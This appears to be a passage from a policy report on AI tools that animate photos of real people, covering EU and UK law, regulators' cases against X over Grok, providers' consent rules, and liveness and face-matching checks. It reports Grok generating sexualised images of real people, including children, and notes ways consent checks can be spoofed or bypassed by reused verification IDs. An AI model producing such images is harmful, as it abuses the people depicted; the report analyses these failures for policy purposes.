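Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, show how much of the problem lies with such sites. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, 46 of whom were women, to deepfake pornography. Their headline figure of one in six women members may overstate the number depicted, because it includes search results for pages that may never have held an image. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were online at the time. More relevant to toolmakers,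 22 members had pages on "gateway" sites, which put a link to a nudify app beside a politician's biography or official portrait. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover these gateways as well as the misuse of open-weight models.

### Marks and labels

For clips that aren't sexual, the AI Act mostly requires disclosure. It splits the duty between the company that supplies the system and the person who publishes the result.

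Under Article 50(2), the provider must mark synthetic output in a machine-readable format so that software can detect it. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems that reached the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately, and older ones had until 2 December. A model released in November, such as Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, therefore had no grace period in the EU, while Grok Imagine, an older system, had until December. Both dates have passed. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine for unmarked output as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, less than half the maximum for breaching the nudification ban.

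Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires deployers to label deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Like the ban, it doesn't cover private users. If a political party publishes a clip of the minister auctioning off the parliament building, it has to disclose that the clip is artificial. If the work is evidently satirical or artistic, the disclosure can be made in a way that doesn't interfere with people's enjoyment of it. A private user who posts the same clip for fun has no such duty, although the file should still contain the provider's mark.

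The marking duty applies directly to a provider's system, but it does not restrict which requests the provider accepts. A company can animate the classmate's photo without her consent and still comply fully with Article 50 if it embeds the required mark. A clip that the ban forbids remains illegal even if it is marked.

### British law on making, hosting and tools

In England and Wales, making a fake intimate video of an adult without consent can be a crime even if nobody else ever sees it. Since January 2024, it has been an offence to share an intimate image without consent, including one that only appears to show the person. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added offences of creating such an image of an adult and of requesting one, and the government brought them into force in February 2026. Prosecutors have to show that the person depicted didn't consent and that the accused didn't reasonably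 believe otherwise. They don't have to prove that the accused meant to distress that person.

A user charged with the offence of requesting a clip cannot defend himself by saying that the software, or a stranger online, made it.

The British definition of an intimate image is also wider than the EU's, since it includes images of someone whose genitals, buttocks or breasts are covered only by underwear. A man in Leeds who animates the nurse in her underwear may commit a crime, even though the system that rendered the clip could comply with the EU ban. A provider that serves both markets should follow the wider definition.

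The creation offence punishes people, and a company that runs a general tool is unlikely to be prosecuted under it. In December 2025 the government announced a separate ban on tools built to undress people in images. In January 2026 it chose to include the ban in the Crime and Policing Bill, then before Parliament. The bill already contained an offence aimed at AI tools made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images. Both measures, like the first half of the EU ban, depend on a tool's purpose. Neither covers the EU's second situation, in which a general system breaks the law because its safeguards are poor.

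British duties on hosts come from the Online Safety Act, which the regulator Ofcom enforces. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that an AI-generated image shared by a user on a social network counts as user-generated content, just as a handmade image would. A chatbot falls outside the Act if it lets users interact only with the chatbot itself, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and can't generate pornography. Many video generators fit that description. If a generator can produce pornography, the Act mainly requires age checks, which keep children from using it but don't protect the adults shown in its videos.

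In May 2026 Ofcom confirmed codes under which platforms and search services are to use hash-matching, according to MLex's *Platforms told to use detection tech against non-consensual intimate images in UK* (2026). The platform computes a digital fingerprint of a known abusive image and blocks uploads whose fingerprint matches. Ofcom (2026) warned companies on 9 September that they had only weeks left to put measures in place. Shultz and colleagues note that British rules now also require removal within 48 hours, as in the US, while EU law sets no fixed deadline. Hash-matching should catch reposts of a clip, but it misses newly generated clips because their fingerprints are new. The American duty to remove identical copies has the same weakness.

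### The cases against X and xAI

Regulators faced their first large test in late 2025 and early 2026, when X users used Grok to undress real people, including children, in photos. This happened before the EU ban began, so the authorities have to rely mainly on older laws.

On 12 January 2026, Ofcom opened its investigation into the company that runs X over its duties as a host. X's first public response put the responsibility on users. In a statement quoted by Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), it warned that anyone who prompted Grok for illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X then limited how users could edit pictures of people. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* reports that Ofcom called this a "welcome development" but kept the case open, and that the UK's data protection regulator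 also started an inquiry.

Ofcom's question is whether X met its own duties under the Online Safety Act, which requires a host to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps to keep people from encountering it. X is right that its users are responsible for what they ask for, and British law now makes the request itself a crime, but a host can fail in both duties however guilty its users are. X's better defence is that it acted proportionately once it understood the problem.

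In mid-October, Ofcom narrowed its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found that, in certain circumstances, accounts without a completed age check could see pornography on X. X fixed this at once, and Ofcom set aside the duties concerning children without making findings on them. It is now focusing on illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom hasn't issued a provisional notice, which would set out its case and let X respond before any final decision. A fine could reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, a court can order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw, or internet providers to block the site. Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year.

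The European Commission has also yet to decide its case against X under the Digital Services Act, including whether X should have assessed the risks of Grok. The Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce systemic risks from their services. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle rejects the possible defence that Grok is a separate product, concluding from the legal and technical links between Grok and X that every variant of Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it.

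The answer will also affect the new ban. The European Union has given the Commission the power to enforce the AI Act against AI systems embedded in very large platforms, and the starting point is the platform's own risk assessment. This works badly if the platform can leave the system out.

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban or should have enforced its existing law. Enforcement might well have been enough for X, which the Digital Services Act covers because X distributes images to the public. The ban also covers companies without a public platform for the Act to regulate, including those that sell a video model to app developers or deliver each clip privately to its user.

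The Commission fined X €120 million over the design of its blue checkmarks, not over Grok, Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. X is asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and the US Justice Department applied in September to support X. Investigators also opened a data protection case against X over the images, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*.

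Two women have gone to court themselves. One of them, Jess Asato, a Labour MP who campaigns against nudification tools, has brought a claim over Grok in the High Court in London, seeking permanent safeguards. Unlike a fine, such an order would put the company in contempt if it later loosened the safeguards. X introduced its current limits on editing under pressure and could otherwise loosen them once the pressure eases. The company could reply that the limits already exist, so the court has nothing left to order. The strength of that argument depends on whether the limits work and what would stop the company from removing them.

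Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Elon Musk, sued xAI in New York in January 2026 over sexualised images that Grok had made of her. Her lawyers argue that Grok is a defective product, unreasonably dangerous in its design. This avoids some of the uncertainty about platform immunity under Section 230, because the complaint concerns what xAI built rather than what a user published. xAI moved the case to federal court and sued her in Texas, arguing that the terms of service she had accepted required her to bring her claims there.

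That defence is compatible with Grok having made the images. It also works only against a depicted person who has an account. If the nurse in Leeds never signed up, she hasn't agreed to anything.

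## What the main providers allow

A lawsuit like St. Clair's comes after the harm is done. Whether a clip gets made in the first place depends on the provider's own rules, which the company can change quickly. Providers' rules differ most on ordinary requests, such as the classmate's dance, where nothing in the instruction looks wrong.

### Four kinds of rule

A provider's rule on photos of people usually belongs to one of four kinds:

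1. No real people. The provider refuses every photo that it takes to show a real person.
2. Attestation. The provider accepts the photo once the requester declares that the depicted person has consented, and checks nothing.
3. Consent verification. The provider animates someone's likeness only after checking that this person took part in giving permission.
4. Content limits only. The provider accepts anybody's photo and refuses certain clips, such as sexual or fraudulent ones.

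The six test requests come out very differently under these rules.

| Request | No real people | Attestation | Consent verification | Content limits only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfie | Refused | Accepted after a tick | Accepted after a recording | Accepted |
| Grandfather | Refused | Unclear who can tick for him | Refused, since he can't take part | Accepted |
| Classmate | Refused | Accepted if the student lies | Refused unless the classmate takes part | Accepted |
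| Politician | Refused | Accepted only if the user lies | Refused unless she takes part | Accepted unless deceptive |
| Birthday child | Refused | Accepted if the guest ticks anyway | Depends on whether a parent can act for the child | Accepted |
| Licensed actor | Refused | Accepted | Accepted if the actor takes part | Accepted |

A ban on animating real people requires software that can tell a real face from an invented one. Detectors often can't, so the filmmaker with an invented heroine is likely to be blocked too. The depicted person doesn't have to do anything, and the ban doesn't depend on anyone telling the truth. It harms only users with good reasons, including the woman who just wants to see herself surf.

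An attestation rule assumes that the requester knows whether the depicted person has agreed and will answer honestly. An honest user only has to click once. If the requester lies, the burden falls on the depicted person, who has to discover the clip for herself. The rule also stops a scrupulous satirist from animating a photo of a minister who hasn't agreed, while a user who ticks the consent box without reading it gets the clip.

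Verification works only if the depicted person is alive, reachable and willing to show a company her face. Some of the burden falls on people who would gladly have agreed to a friend's joke but don't want to make a recording for it. The rule stops the former boyfriend, but also the grandson and the satirist, who have done nothing wrong.

A provider that relies on content limits alone assumes that harm is visible in the instruction or the finished clip. This approach suits the satirist and the grandson best, but the depicted person has to find the clip, decide that it breaks a rule and report it.

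A company can combine these approaches, for instance by accepting attestation for private adults and blocking public figures. OpenAI tried the first three in less than sixteen months.

### OpenAI's changes of rule

When OpenAI launched Sora in December 2024, most users could not upload pictures of people. OpenAI allowed a subset of users to do so, promised to monitor their use closely, and excluded images of minors. Artists had told the company that animating photos of people was a powerful tool, but OpenAI considered it too open to abuse to give to everyone at once. Its policy forbade using another person's likeness without permission.

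A pilot like this is a sensible way to learn how people behave, but only if the results shape the next rule. Outsiders can't tell whether they did, because neither of OpenAI's two later safety documents on Sora reports what the pilot found.

OpenAI tightened the rule when it launched Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. According to its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the company restricted uploads showing a photorealistic person, allowed no video uploads, and blocked public figures in clips made from text. It also blocked other real people, except users who verified their consent by recording a cameo, the reusable likeness that Katie Notopoulos left open to strangers.

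By 23 March 2026, OpenAI had loosened the rule. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) explains that users could animate photos of family and friends "after attesting that they have consent from people featured" and that they had the rights to the photo. OpenAI had kept cameos but renamed them "characters". Public figures stayed blocked unless they had made a character of themselves, so a contract from a licensed actor's agency wouldn't have satisfied the rule without the actor's participation.

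For those few weeks, people depicted in the app's videos had different controls depending on whether they had a character or someone else had uploaded their photo. Someone with a character chose who could use it and could withdraw that access at any time. She could see every video made with it, including other people's unpublished drafts, and delete any of them. She could also set stricter limits against embarrassing scenes or major changes to her appearance, which might have spared Notopoulos the pregnancy video. OpenAI described no such controls for someone whose friend, or supposed friend, had uploaded her photo, though she could report a clip if she came across it.

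OpenAI made up for the weaker evidence of consent with tighter content limits. Clips from uploaded photos of people had to pass stricter checks than clips with characters, and always carried a watermark when shared. That is the right direction, since a provider should allow less when it is less sure of consent. But OpenAI didn't list the limits, so neither a user nor the classmate could know in advance whether the clip of the classmate dancing would pass.

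OpenAI also loosened its rules on children after its blanket ban of 2024. The Sora 2 system card describes tighter limits on clips made from images that seemed to show a minor. In March 2026, users could animate photos with children or "young-looking persons" under still stricter limits. The party guest who wanted to see the candles go out would therefore have been refused in 2024 and asked to tick a box in 2026. By ticking it, he would declare that the people shown had consented, which a five-year-old can't do. A parent would have had the same difficulty. OpenAI could have asked who was consenting on the child's behalf. A liar could still have got past that question, but it would have prompted an honest guest to ask the mother.

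### The end of Sora, and what OpenAI offers now

There was almost no time to see whether the attestation rule worked. OpenAI announced on 24 March that it was giving up Sora, one day after the date on its explanation of the rule. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reported that the app was using a great deal of computing power and that OpenAI wanted to concentrate on business products. Downloads had fallen 45% by January. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, estimated that Sora cost $1 million a day for fewer than 500,000 daily users. None of this concerns consent, so the closure doesn't show whether the tick box was effective.

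The Sora app and website closed on 26 April 2026. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, users could export their videos, and the company would permanently delete the data associated with their use of Sora after any final export period. People who appeared in a video could review and delete it only while OpenAI hosted it, so they cannot do the same with exported copies.

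Software companies could keep using the model for another five months. OpenAI's *Video generation with Sora* confirms that the company shut down the Sora 2 models and the developer interface on 24 September 2026, without a direct replacement.

OpenAI still offers a way to animate photos, though. On 4 November it released Images 2.6, a new image model for ChatGPT. 송 (2026) reported in *챗GPT 이미지 2.6, 프롬프트 한 줄로 GIF 생성…전 요금제 대상이지만 순차 배포* that the model turns a text description or a photo into a looping GIF, and that OpenAI is rolling the feature out in stages to users on every plan. A GIF has no sound and usually lasts a few seconds, so it is unsuitable for faking a minister's speech, but it can still make the nurse appear to stagger down a ward. In 2025 OpenAI stated that its usage policies prohibited using another person's likeness without permission, and that general rule should cover GIFs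 as well as videos. The upload declaration and the characters were features of Sora and were discontinued with it.

Sora may return under another owner. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported the plan. According to 杨's (2026) summary, *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, OpenAI is negotiating with a film-technology startup whose founders include the producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, Sora's former head of research. The startup would turn Sora into a professional tool for film-makers. The two sides haven't settled terms, and it is unclear whether the startup would receive the model's weights, the parameters needed to run it. If it did, it would have to write its own rule on photos of people, because none of OpenAI's three rules is built into the weights.

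### Google's rules differ by product

Google has no single answer to whether a user may animate a stranger. The answer depends on which of its products the user opens.

For ordinary video generation, where the user uploads a picture and describes a scene, Google relies mainly on content limits. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (May 2026) covers the model behind video generation in the Gemini app, YouTube and Google's Flow studio. It contains no rule on photos of strangers and refers users to Google's general Prohibited Use Policy for generative AI. The December 2024 version of that policy banned non-consensual intimate imagery and impersonating someone, "living or dead", without disclosure in order to deceive. Those rules clearly allow the grandson's clip of the wedding and a labelled clip of the minister's auction. They probably also allow the classmate's dance, because a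 dance is neither intimate nor, on its face, an attempt to deceive.

The model card describes one restriction on speech. Gemini Omni can change what people say in an existing video, but Google DeepMind was withholding that ability while it worked out how to offer it responsibly. The worry is reasonable, but a user could get a similar result with a photo. Someone who can't alter a minister's words in a video could take a still from it and ask for a new clip in which she speaks. Under the card, only the general policy covers such a request.

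Google's developer instructions for Veo, its older video model, were more exact about age. In late 2025, they listed "allow_adult" as the only available value of the setting for generating people in clips made from images with Veo 3.1. A developer therefore couldn't have made the birthday child's clip through Google, even with the parents' signed consent. Developers in the EU and the UK were also limited to adults for clips made from text alone.

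Avatars, Google's reusable likenesses, come under a much stricter rule. *Google's wild Gemini tool that creates a talking, moving AI clone* (Sharma, 2026) describes the version in the Gemini app, which Google was rolling out widely to paying subscribers in June. Users must be at least 18 and create the likeness live on their phone's camera, turning their head and speaking numbers aloud. In July Google brought personal avatars to Vids, its video editor for office users, where a selfie and a short voice recording were enough. Google restricted each Vids avatar to the account holder's own likeness to prevent misuse, according to *Google Vids just became a far more capable video maker* (Bonggolto, 2026).

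So Google requires the most of people who want to appear in their own videos and the least of people who upload someone else's picture. This is partly excusable because an avatar includes the person's voice and can appear in any number of clips, so a stolen one would do more damage than a single animated photo. But a stranger could embarrass the nurse with just one clip made from her photo.

### The photo avatars in Google Vids

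For a short time in November 2026, Google Vids used both the strict and the lenient approach. According to HelenTech's *Google Vids、アップロードした画像からカスタムアバターを作成可能に* (2026), Google announced on 2 November that Vids users could create a custom avatar from an uploaded image. Mehta (2026) describes the steps in *Creating your own avatar in Google Vids just got a lot easier*. The user opens a new project, chooses to design a custom avatar, clicks "Upload image", reads advice on choosing a good picture and uploads one. Vids then processes and enhances the picture, after which the avatar can be used in a clip.

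Mehta presents this as a way to make a digital twin of yourself, and most people would presumably use it for that. But none of the steps requires users to show, or even declare, that they are the person in the picture. The software could run a hidden check after the upload, perhaps for famous faces. As described, the feature applies content limits at most, although the neighbouring option in the same editor was tied to the account holder.

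Google did require an avatar made from a photo to speak in one of the stock voices, whereas a personal avatar could use the account holder's own. This protects people from having their voices copied, and friends who know the nurse might notice that the voice is wrong. It does little for her if the audience is patients who have never heard her speak. Mehta also mentions, as a convenience, that users can upload several photos to give an avatar several looks, but someone who has saved a dozen pictures of the nurse could do the same.

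Google was already rolling the feature out to Workspace customers (organisations that pay for its office software) and planned to extend it to people with personal accounts, but it postponed that step a day after the announcement. McNeal (2026), in *Google Vids now lets you create a personal avatar at no cost*, reports that the company gave neither a reason nor a new date. The timing would fit second thoughts about strangers' photos, a software fault or a shortage of computing power equally well.

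On 17 November Google (2026) began letting anyone create a personal avatar for free from a selfie and a voice recording. Users start by scanning a QR code, and McNeal notes that the avatar is bound to the account holder's likeness. The free version also lets people design a custom avatar and choose its look and voice, but McNeal does not say whether the look can again come from an uploaded photo. The written rule is therefore clear for account-bound avatars, but in early December a user with a personal account would have to check the menu to find out whether photo avatars are available.

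The episode shows why a company's policy needs to be checked for each feature. In early November, Google required the person's participation for avatars made with one button but not for those made with another.

### xAI's content limits

xAI's rule has become longer and more specific without changing kind. The policy that xAI (2025) put into force in January 2025 dealt with likeness in two short lines. Users were not to violate a person's privacy or right of publicity, and not to depict anyone's likeness "in a pornographic manner". The current version, which SpaceXSI (2026) issued under the company's new name, took effect on 14 August 2026. It keeps both lines and adds bans on undressing real people or otherwise putting their image into an intimate or sexual context, on deceptive impersonation, and on portraying someone in a defamatory manner or a false light.

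ConductAtlas, a policy-tracking service, had already found the undressing clause in place on 12 July (*Prohibition on Nudifying Real Persons*, 2026). It counts a clause of this type on 238 of the 343 platforms it follows, which looks too high. Its examples from other platforms include a ban on libel at Character.AI and a ban on selling tokens with stock avatars at Synthesia, so the category evidently covers much more than nudification.

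SpaceXSI's wording on sexual content is stricter than the EU's new ban, because it makes no exception for a person who has explicitly consented. The rest of its wording leaves a great deal to interpretation. "False light" is a term from American privacy law for publicity that gives a false and highly offensive impression of someone. As an American court would read it, the term covers the nurse staggering drunkenly round her ward, but covers the classmate dancing only if the dance is humiliating. A literal reading would forbid almost every animated photo, since the person in it never made those movements.

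Referring to the right of publicity also makes the company's rule vary by state. The same clip could break it in Tennessee and comply with it in New York, and few users will look up the difference.

The policy doesn't require the requester to declare that the depicted person has agreed, let alone prove it. Public figures have the same protection as everyone else. The policy also bans sexualising or exploiting children, but a party guest may still animate a child's birthday photo. It has no separate rule for the dead.

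The company has also set limits in the software. In January 2026, under pressure over Grok's images of undressed people, it announced that it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that the block applied to all X users, including paying ones. SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) reported a second, narrower limit, under which Grok would no longer generate images of real people in a state of undress "where it is illegal".

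Under that second condition, a person's protection depends on which law the company applies to the request, and for a web service that is usually the law where the user is. Suppose the nurse lives in Leeds and her former boyfriend has moved to a country with no law on such images. English criminal law protects her, but the filter would be based on his location. The written policy bans undressing real people everywhere, so where the filter is narrower than the policy, a requester can break the rule without being blocked.

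Enforcement then falls to the person in the picture. xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* explains that she can report an intimate image of herself without an account, which is better than requiring her to join the service. But the procedure starts from the Grok conversation or public link containing the image, which someone who has only seen a copy in a group chat won't have. She can still email the company, but she will have to explain her complaint without a link to the image.

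### ByteDance and CapCut

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, takes the opposite approach in CapCut, its video-editing app. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that the company blocked input images containing real faces when it added its Seedance 2.0 model to the app for paying users in the United States, Japan, parts of Europe and many other countries. The safeguards followed a dispute with Hollywood studios over a clip with the likenesses of two film stars, but they also cover photos of private individuals, including the user's own selfies.

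By one count CapCut has 736 million monthly mobile users, so this may be the industry's most widely seen ban on real people, even though only paying users can run the model. The ban applies only to faces, so it does not cover the man with the heron tattoo.

ByteDance also supplies the model to other businesses, some of which resell it, and *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* found it unclear whether CapCut's safeguards extend to clips made through those businesses. One reseller, APIYI, requires a liveness check for real faces. This would suit the advertising firm with the licensed actor better than CapCut's ban does, if the actor is willing to do the check on camera. Someone using another app built on Seedance may face either rule, or a looser one, and is unlikely to know which company set it.

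### Runway, HeyGen, Midjourney, Meta and Kling

Other companies' positions fit the same four kinds, though the ones below date from product launches in 2024 and 2025 and may have changed since. In October 2024, Runway announced a prominent-person filter for Act-One, its tool for transferring an actor's performance to a character image. The filter would detect and block attempts to depict public figures.

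HeyGen, which makes talking avatars for businesses, asked people to record a spoken statement of consent before it built an avatar from video footage of them. In May 2025 it released Avatar IV, which needed only one photo, a script and a voice. A photo can't contain spoken consent, so HeyGen treated avatars made from video and from photos differently, as Google Vids did a year and a half later.

Midjourney's first video model, released in June 2025, let users upload a picture to use as the opening frame. Meta's "Imagine me" feature, from 2024, made still pictures and required users to photograph their own faces from several angles first. Kling belongs to the Chinese company Kuaishou, and China's deep-synthesis rules require a prompt for separate consent, which at best means the user attests to having that consent.

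### The 2026 rules side by side

The table below shows the answers to the same questions for the companies with rules dated 2026. The Sora column describes the app's last weeks, and the Google upload column uses the older documents described above where the model card has gaps.

| Question | OpenAI's Sora (closed) | Google: ordinary uploads | Google: personal avatars | xAI's Grok | ByteDance's CapCut |
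|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May a user animate a stranger? | Only with attested consent | No specific ban | No | Yes, within content limits | No |
| What must the user declare or prove? | Declare consent and rights to the photo | Nothing specific to the photo | Supply own face and voice | Nothing specific to the photo | Nothing, since real faces are blocked |
| Public figures | Blocked unless they made a character | No deceptive impersonation | Only as account holders | Same limits as for anyone | Blocked |
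| Children | Stricter limits | Adults only for Veo developers in 2025 | Over-18s only in the Gemini app | No sexualisation or exploitation | Blocked |
| The dead | No separate rule | No deceptive impersonation | Impossible | No separate rule | Blocked if the filter sees a real face |
| EU and UK | No separate rule | Adults only for Veo developers in 2025 | No separate rule | Undressed images blocked where illegal | Available in parts of Europe |

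The row on dead people has the least in it, although old family photos are among the most popular things to animate. Google's ban on deceptive impersonation is the only written provision in the table that mentions dead people, and it concerns fraud more than relatives' feelings. A grandson who wants to do the right thing can learn from these policies whether the software is likely to accept a family wedding photo, but not that he should ask his grandmother before animating it.

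Few of these policies set out separate terms for users in the EU and the UK, but the law there applies whether or not a provider mentions it. SpaceXSI has a general clause forbidding content that is illegal in the relevant jurisdiction. The clause is accurate, but to follow it users would have to know, for example, how English law defines an intimate image. Far more people would learn the rules from a sentence next to the upload button.

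## Proving that the depicted person agreed

An attestation gives a provider only the requester's word that the depicted person agreed. Consent verification collects evidence from the depicted person, usually a recording of her face and voice. The best checks show fairly reliably that the right living person was in front of a camera, but they show much less about what she thought she was agreeing to.

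### How a check works

A complete check has seven steps:

1. Capture. The depicted person records herself live, on the provider's own page or app, so that nobody can submit an old file.
2. Prompt. The provider gives her something unpredictable to say or do, such as reading out a new code.
3. Match. Software compares her face, and her voice if there is one, with the photo or footage that the requester wants to use.
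4. Binding. The provider attaches the result to an account.
5. Permission. She decides who may use her likeness, for what and for how long.
6. Log. The provider records each use where she can see it.
7. Withdrawal. She can end the permission.

*What is the consent process for creating an Express Avatar*, from the talking-avatar company D-ID, explains that people must record a consent statement by webcam and read out a passcode that changes each time. Software then compares a transcript of the recording with the script, and the person's face and voice with those in the avatar footage. An old recording won't contain the current passcode, and a stranger who reads the passcode correctly won't match the face in the footage.

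Suppose the nurse's former boyfriend has her staff photo and a holiday video of her. Neither shows her saying today's passcode, so to fake her consent he would need a moving, speaking imitation of her. Generative video companies sell tools that make such imitations, and as the tools improve, consent recordings become easier to fake. *Avatar V* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a HeyGen system that can copy a voice from ten seconds of audio. When trained judges saw one of its clips beside a real recording of the same person, they picked the fake as real in 12 of 54 judgements. An employee reviewing a consent recording would have no real recording to compare it with. A provider therefore needs liveness software as well as human reviewers.

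### Sora's characters

OpenAI's characters, formerly called cameos, had the most complete controls of the four schemes here, though they shut down along with the Sora app. A character showed that its owner had recorded her own face and voice and had chosen who could use them, but not that she agreed to any particular clip.

Katie Notopoulos could inspect and delete other people's clips of her, which partly made up for this. OpenAI also let her block accounts, which stopped them from using her character. These controls would work well for someone who shares a character with five friends, but Notopoulos had opened hers to everyone, so she would have had to review strangers' videos of herself for as long as the setting stayed on.

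### Gemini's avatars

Google builds an avatar directly from a live recording, so there is no separate photo to match. According to *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps*, the user must have a personal account, turn their head and say numbers aloud during the recording, and have no other faces in the background, even in a picture.

According to Google's *Create, use & manage your avatar*, the company may use the recording to verify that a real person is giving permission, but doesn't use it to identify anyone. In the recording, the user reads numbers aloud and turns their head, but doesn't state that they agree. Any agreement comes from the screens around the recording, which people may not read. A son could use his confused father's account and talk him through the recording, and the father would pass every check without understanding what he had made.

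*Google makes Gemini's AI avatars social* (Priyadarshini, 30 October 2026) reported that users could now share their avatars with friends. The owner enters a friend's Gmail address, and the friend has to accept before using the avatar. The owner can set an expiry date, and the friend never gets access to the original recording.

These controls determine who may use the likeness and for how long, but not what they may generate with it. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* warns owners that "you will not have control over what they generate using your avatar". One of Google's suggested prompts is for a silly dance with a friend called Dave. Dave has agreed that this friend may use his avatar, but nobody has asked him about the dance. The same permission would let the friend generate a video of Dave resigning from his job in his own voice.

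Google is stricter on YouTube, where only an avatar's owner can use it to make original videos. This prevents other people from making a fake resignation video, but also a birthday surprise. I think owners should be able to share their avatars, but they should at least see each clip before anyone else does.

### ByteDance's asset library

ByteDance added live verification after a test in February 2026. Pan Tianhong, the founder of the Chinese tech channel MediaStorm, uploaded a photo of his face to Seedance 2.0 and got back a voice nearly identical to his own, although he had supplied no recording of it, TechNode reported. The model had most likely learned his voice from his published videos, in which case it couldn't do the same for someone who has never posted one. ByteDance suspended the feature. Its Jimeng app stopped accepting realistic photos of people as references, and both Jimeng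 and its Doubao app began requiring users to record their own face and voice before making an avatar.

Software companies that use Seedance 2.0 can still animate real people through a library of verified images. ComfyUI's *Seedance 2.0 Real Human* describes how this works in ComfyUI, a program for building image and video workflows. The requester uploads a portrait and receives a link from ByteDance. The depicted person opens the link and completes a liveness check, which takes less than a minute. ByteDance then issues a Group ID for the person and an Asset ID for the image. APIYI adds that the depicted person must log in to their own account on Volcano, ByteDance's cloud service, and take the check personally.

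So the scheme proves that a living person with this face once completed a check, but not that anyone told her what the videos would be. Suppose an actress does the check for a shampoo advertisement. A year later, the agency uploads a different photo of her and enters the saved Group ID. The software compares her face with the original verification and activates the new photo without another liveness check, so she may never hear about it.

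ComfyUI's instructions include no step where the actress can limit the content or see the results. APIYI describes asset IDs as permanent, and the key for deleting assets is issued to its customers, not to the person in the picture. A secure check at the start is of limited use to someone who wants to control her likeness if a business runs every later step.

The library also registers invented faces without a liveness check, so it protects real people only as well as the software can tell their faces from invented ones.

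### HeyGen's consent recording

HeyGen comes closest to getting spoken agreement from the depicted person. HeyGen's *Recording your Consent Video* says that the person in footage used to make a digital twin must read a set consent text aloud, word for word, sometimes including a code. A customer making a twin of someone else can send that person a QR code to record the statement remotely on their own phone. Software compares the geometry of the person's face in the footage and the consent video, according to HeyGen's *Biometric Information Privacy Notice* (2024).

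An employee may read a consent statement because her manager is waiting, so reading it doesn't show that she agreed freely. HeyGen lets customers on its Enterprise plan upload the statement as a video file, while everyone else has to record it live. HeyGen may trust large companies more because they are easier to hold to a contract. But their staff can also find it hard to refuse, and an uploaded file is weaker evidence than a live recording.

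Agreeing to an avatar also doesn't mean agreeing to every script. A sales representative might agree to an avatar for training videos and later find it announcing redundancies to her colleagues. A content filter wouldn't block that script. Liang and colleagues write that a depicted person can ask for the removal of her likeness at any time, but by then her colleagues would already have seen the announcement. Since a company's avatar usually speaks from a written script, it would be better to send her each one for approval, which would take her a minute or two.

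None of this helps when the requester has only a photo, because HeyGen's *Video Avatars API* treats avatars made from photos as a separate product.

### How often the checks fail

The false match rate of face-matching software is the share of comparisons between different people that it wrongly accepts as matches. Its false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold for a match lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate.

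Liveness checks can make a similar pair of errors. Testers measure how often the software accepts an imitation as a living person and how often it rejects a real person.

The four schemes' instructions give no error rates. The best public evidence comes from the Remote Identity Validation Rally, a set of tests run for the US Department of Homeland Security. According to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*, the matching test compared selfies with photos on identity documents, using 1,632 volunteers and three phone models. The best system, Paravision's, made 26 false matches in nearly eight million comparisons between different people.

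Results varied widely between vendors. Three of the 16 systems rejected genuine users more than half the time, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. False matches were also about 11 times as common on the median system when the impostor resembled the victim in age, sex and race. Shufti, another of the better performers, reports 146 false matches in about 7.9 million ordinary comparisons, or one in 54,000. For similar-looking people it reports 50 in 250,000, or one in 5,000, which is the more relevant rate when a woman's sister tries to pass as her.

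Liveness detection did worse in the rally, which tested 18 systems. Six were active, meaning the user has to do something, and 12 were passive and only analysed the images. Biometric Update reported in *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* that only one passive system kept accepted imitations below the testers' limit.

Suppose a provider receives a million enrolments, 990,000 from the right person and 10,000 from impostors who present an imitation of that person. The table applies the liveness results of three vendors, Paravision, Idemia and Identy, to this example. The figures for Identy, an active system, come from Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*.

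| Liveness system | Genuine people rejected | Rejected per million enrolments | Imitations accepted | Accepted per million enrolments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Paravision (passive) | under 0.5% | under 4,950 | 1.7% | 170 |
| Idemia (active) | 4.8% | 47,520 | 3.3% | 330 |
| Identy (active) | 6% | 59,400 | 0% | 0 |

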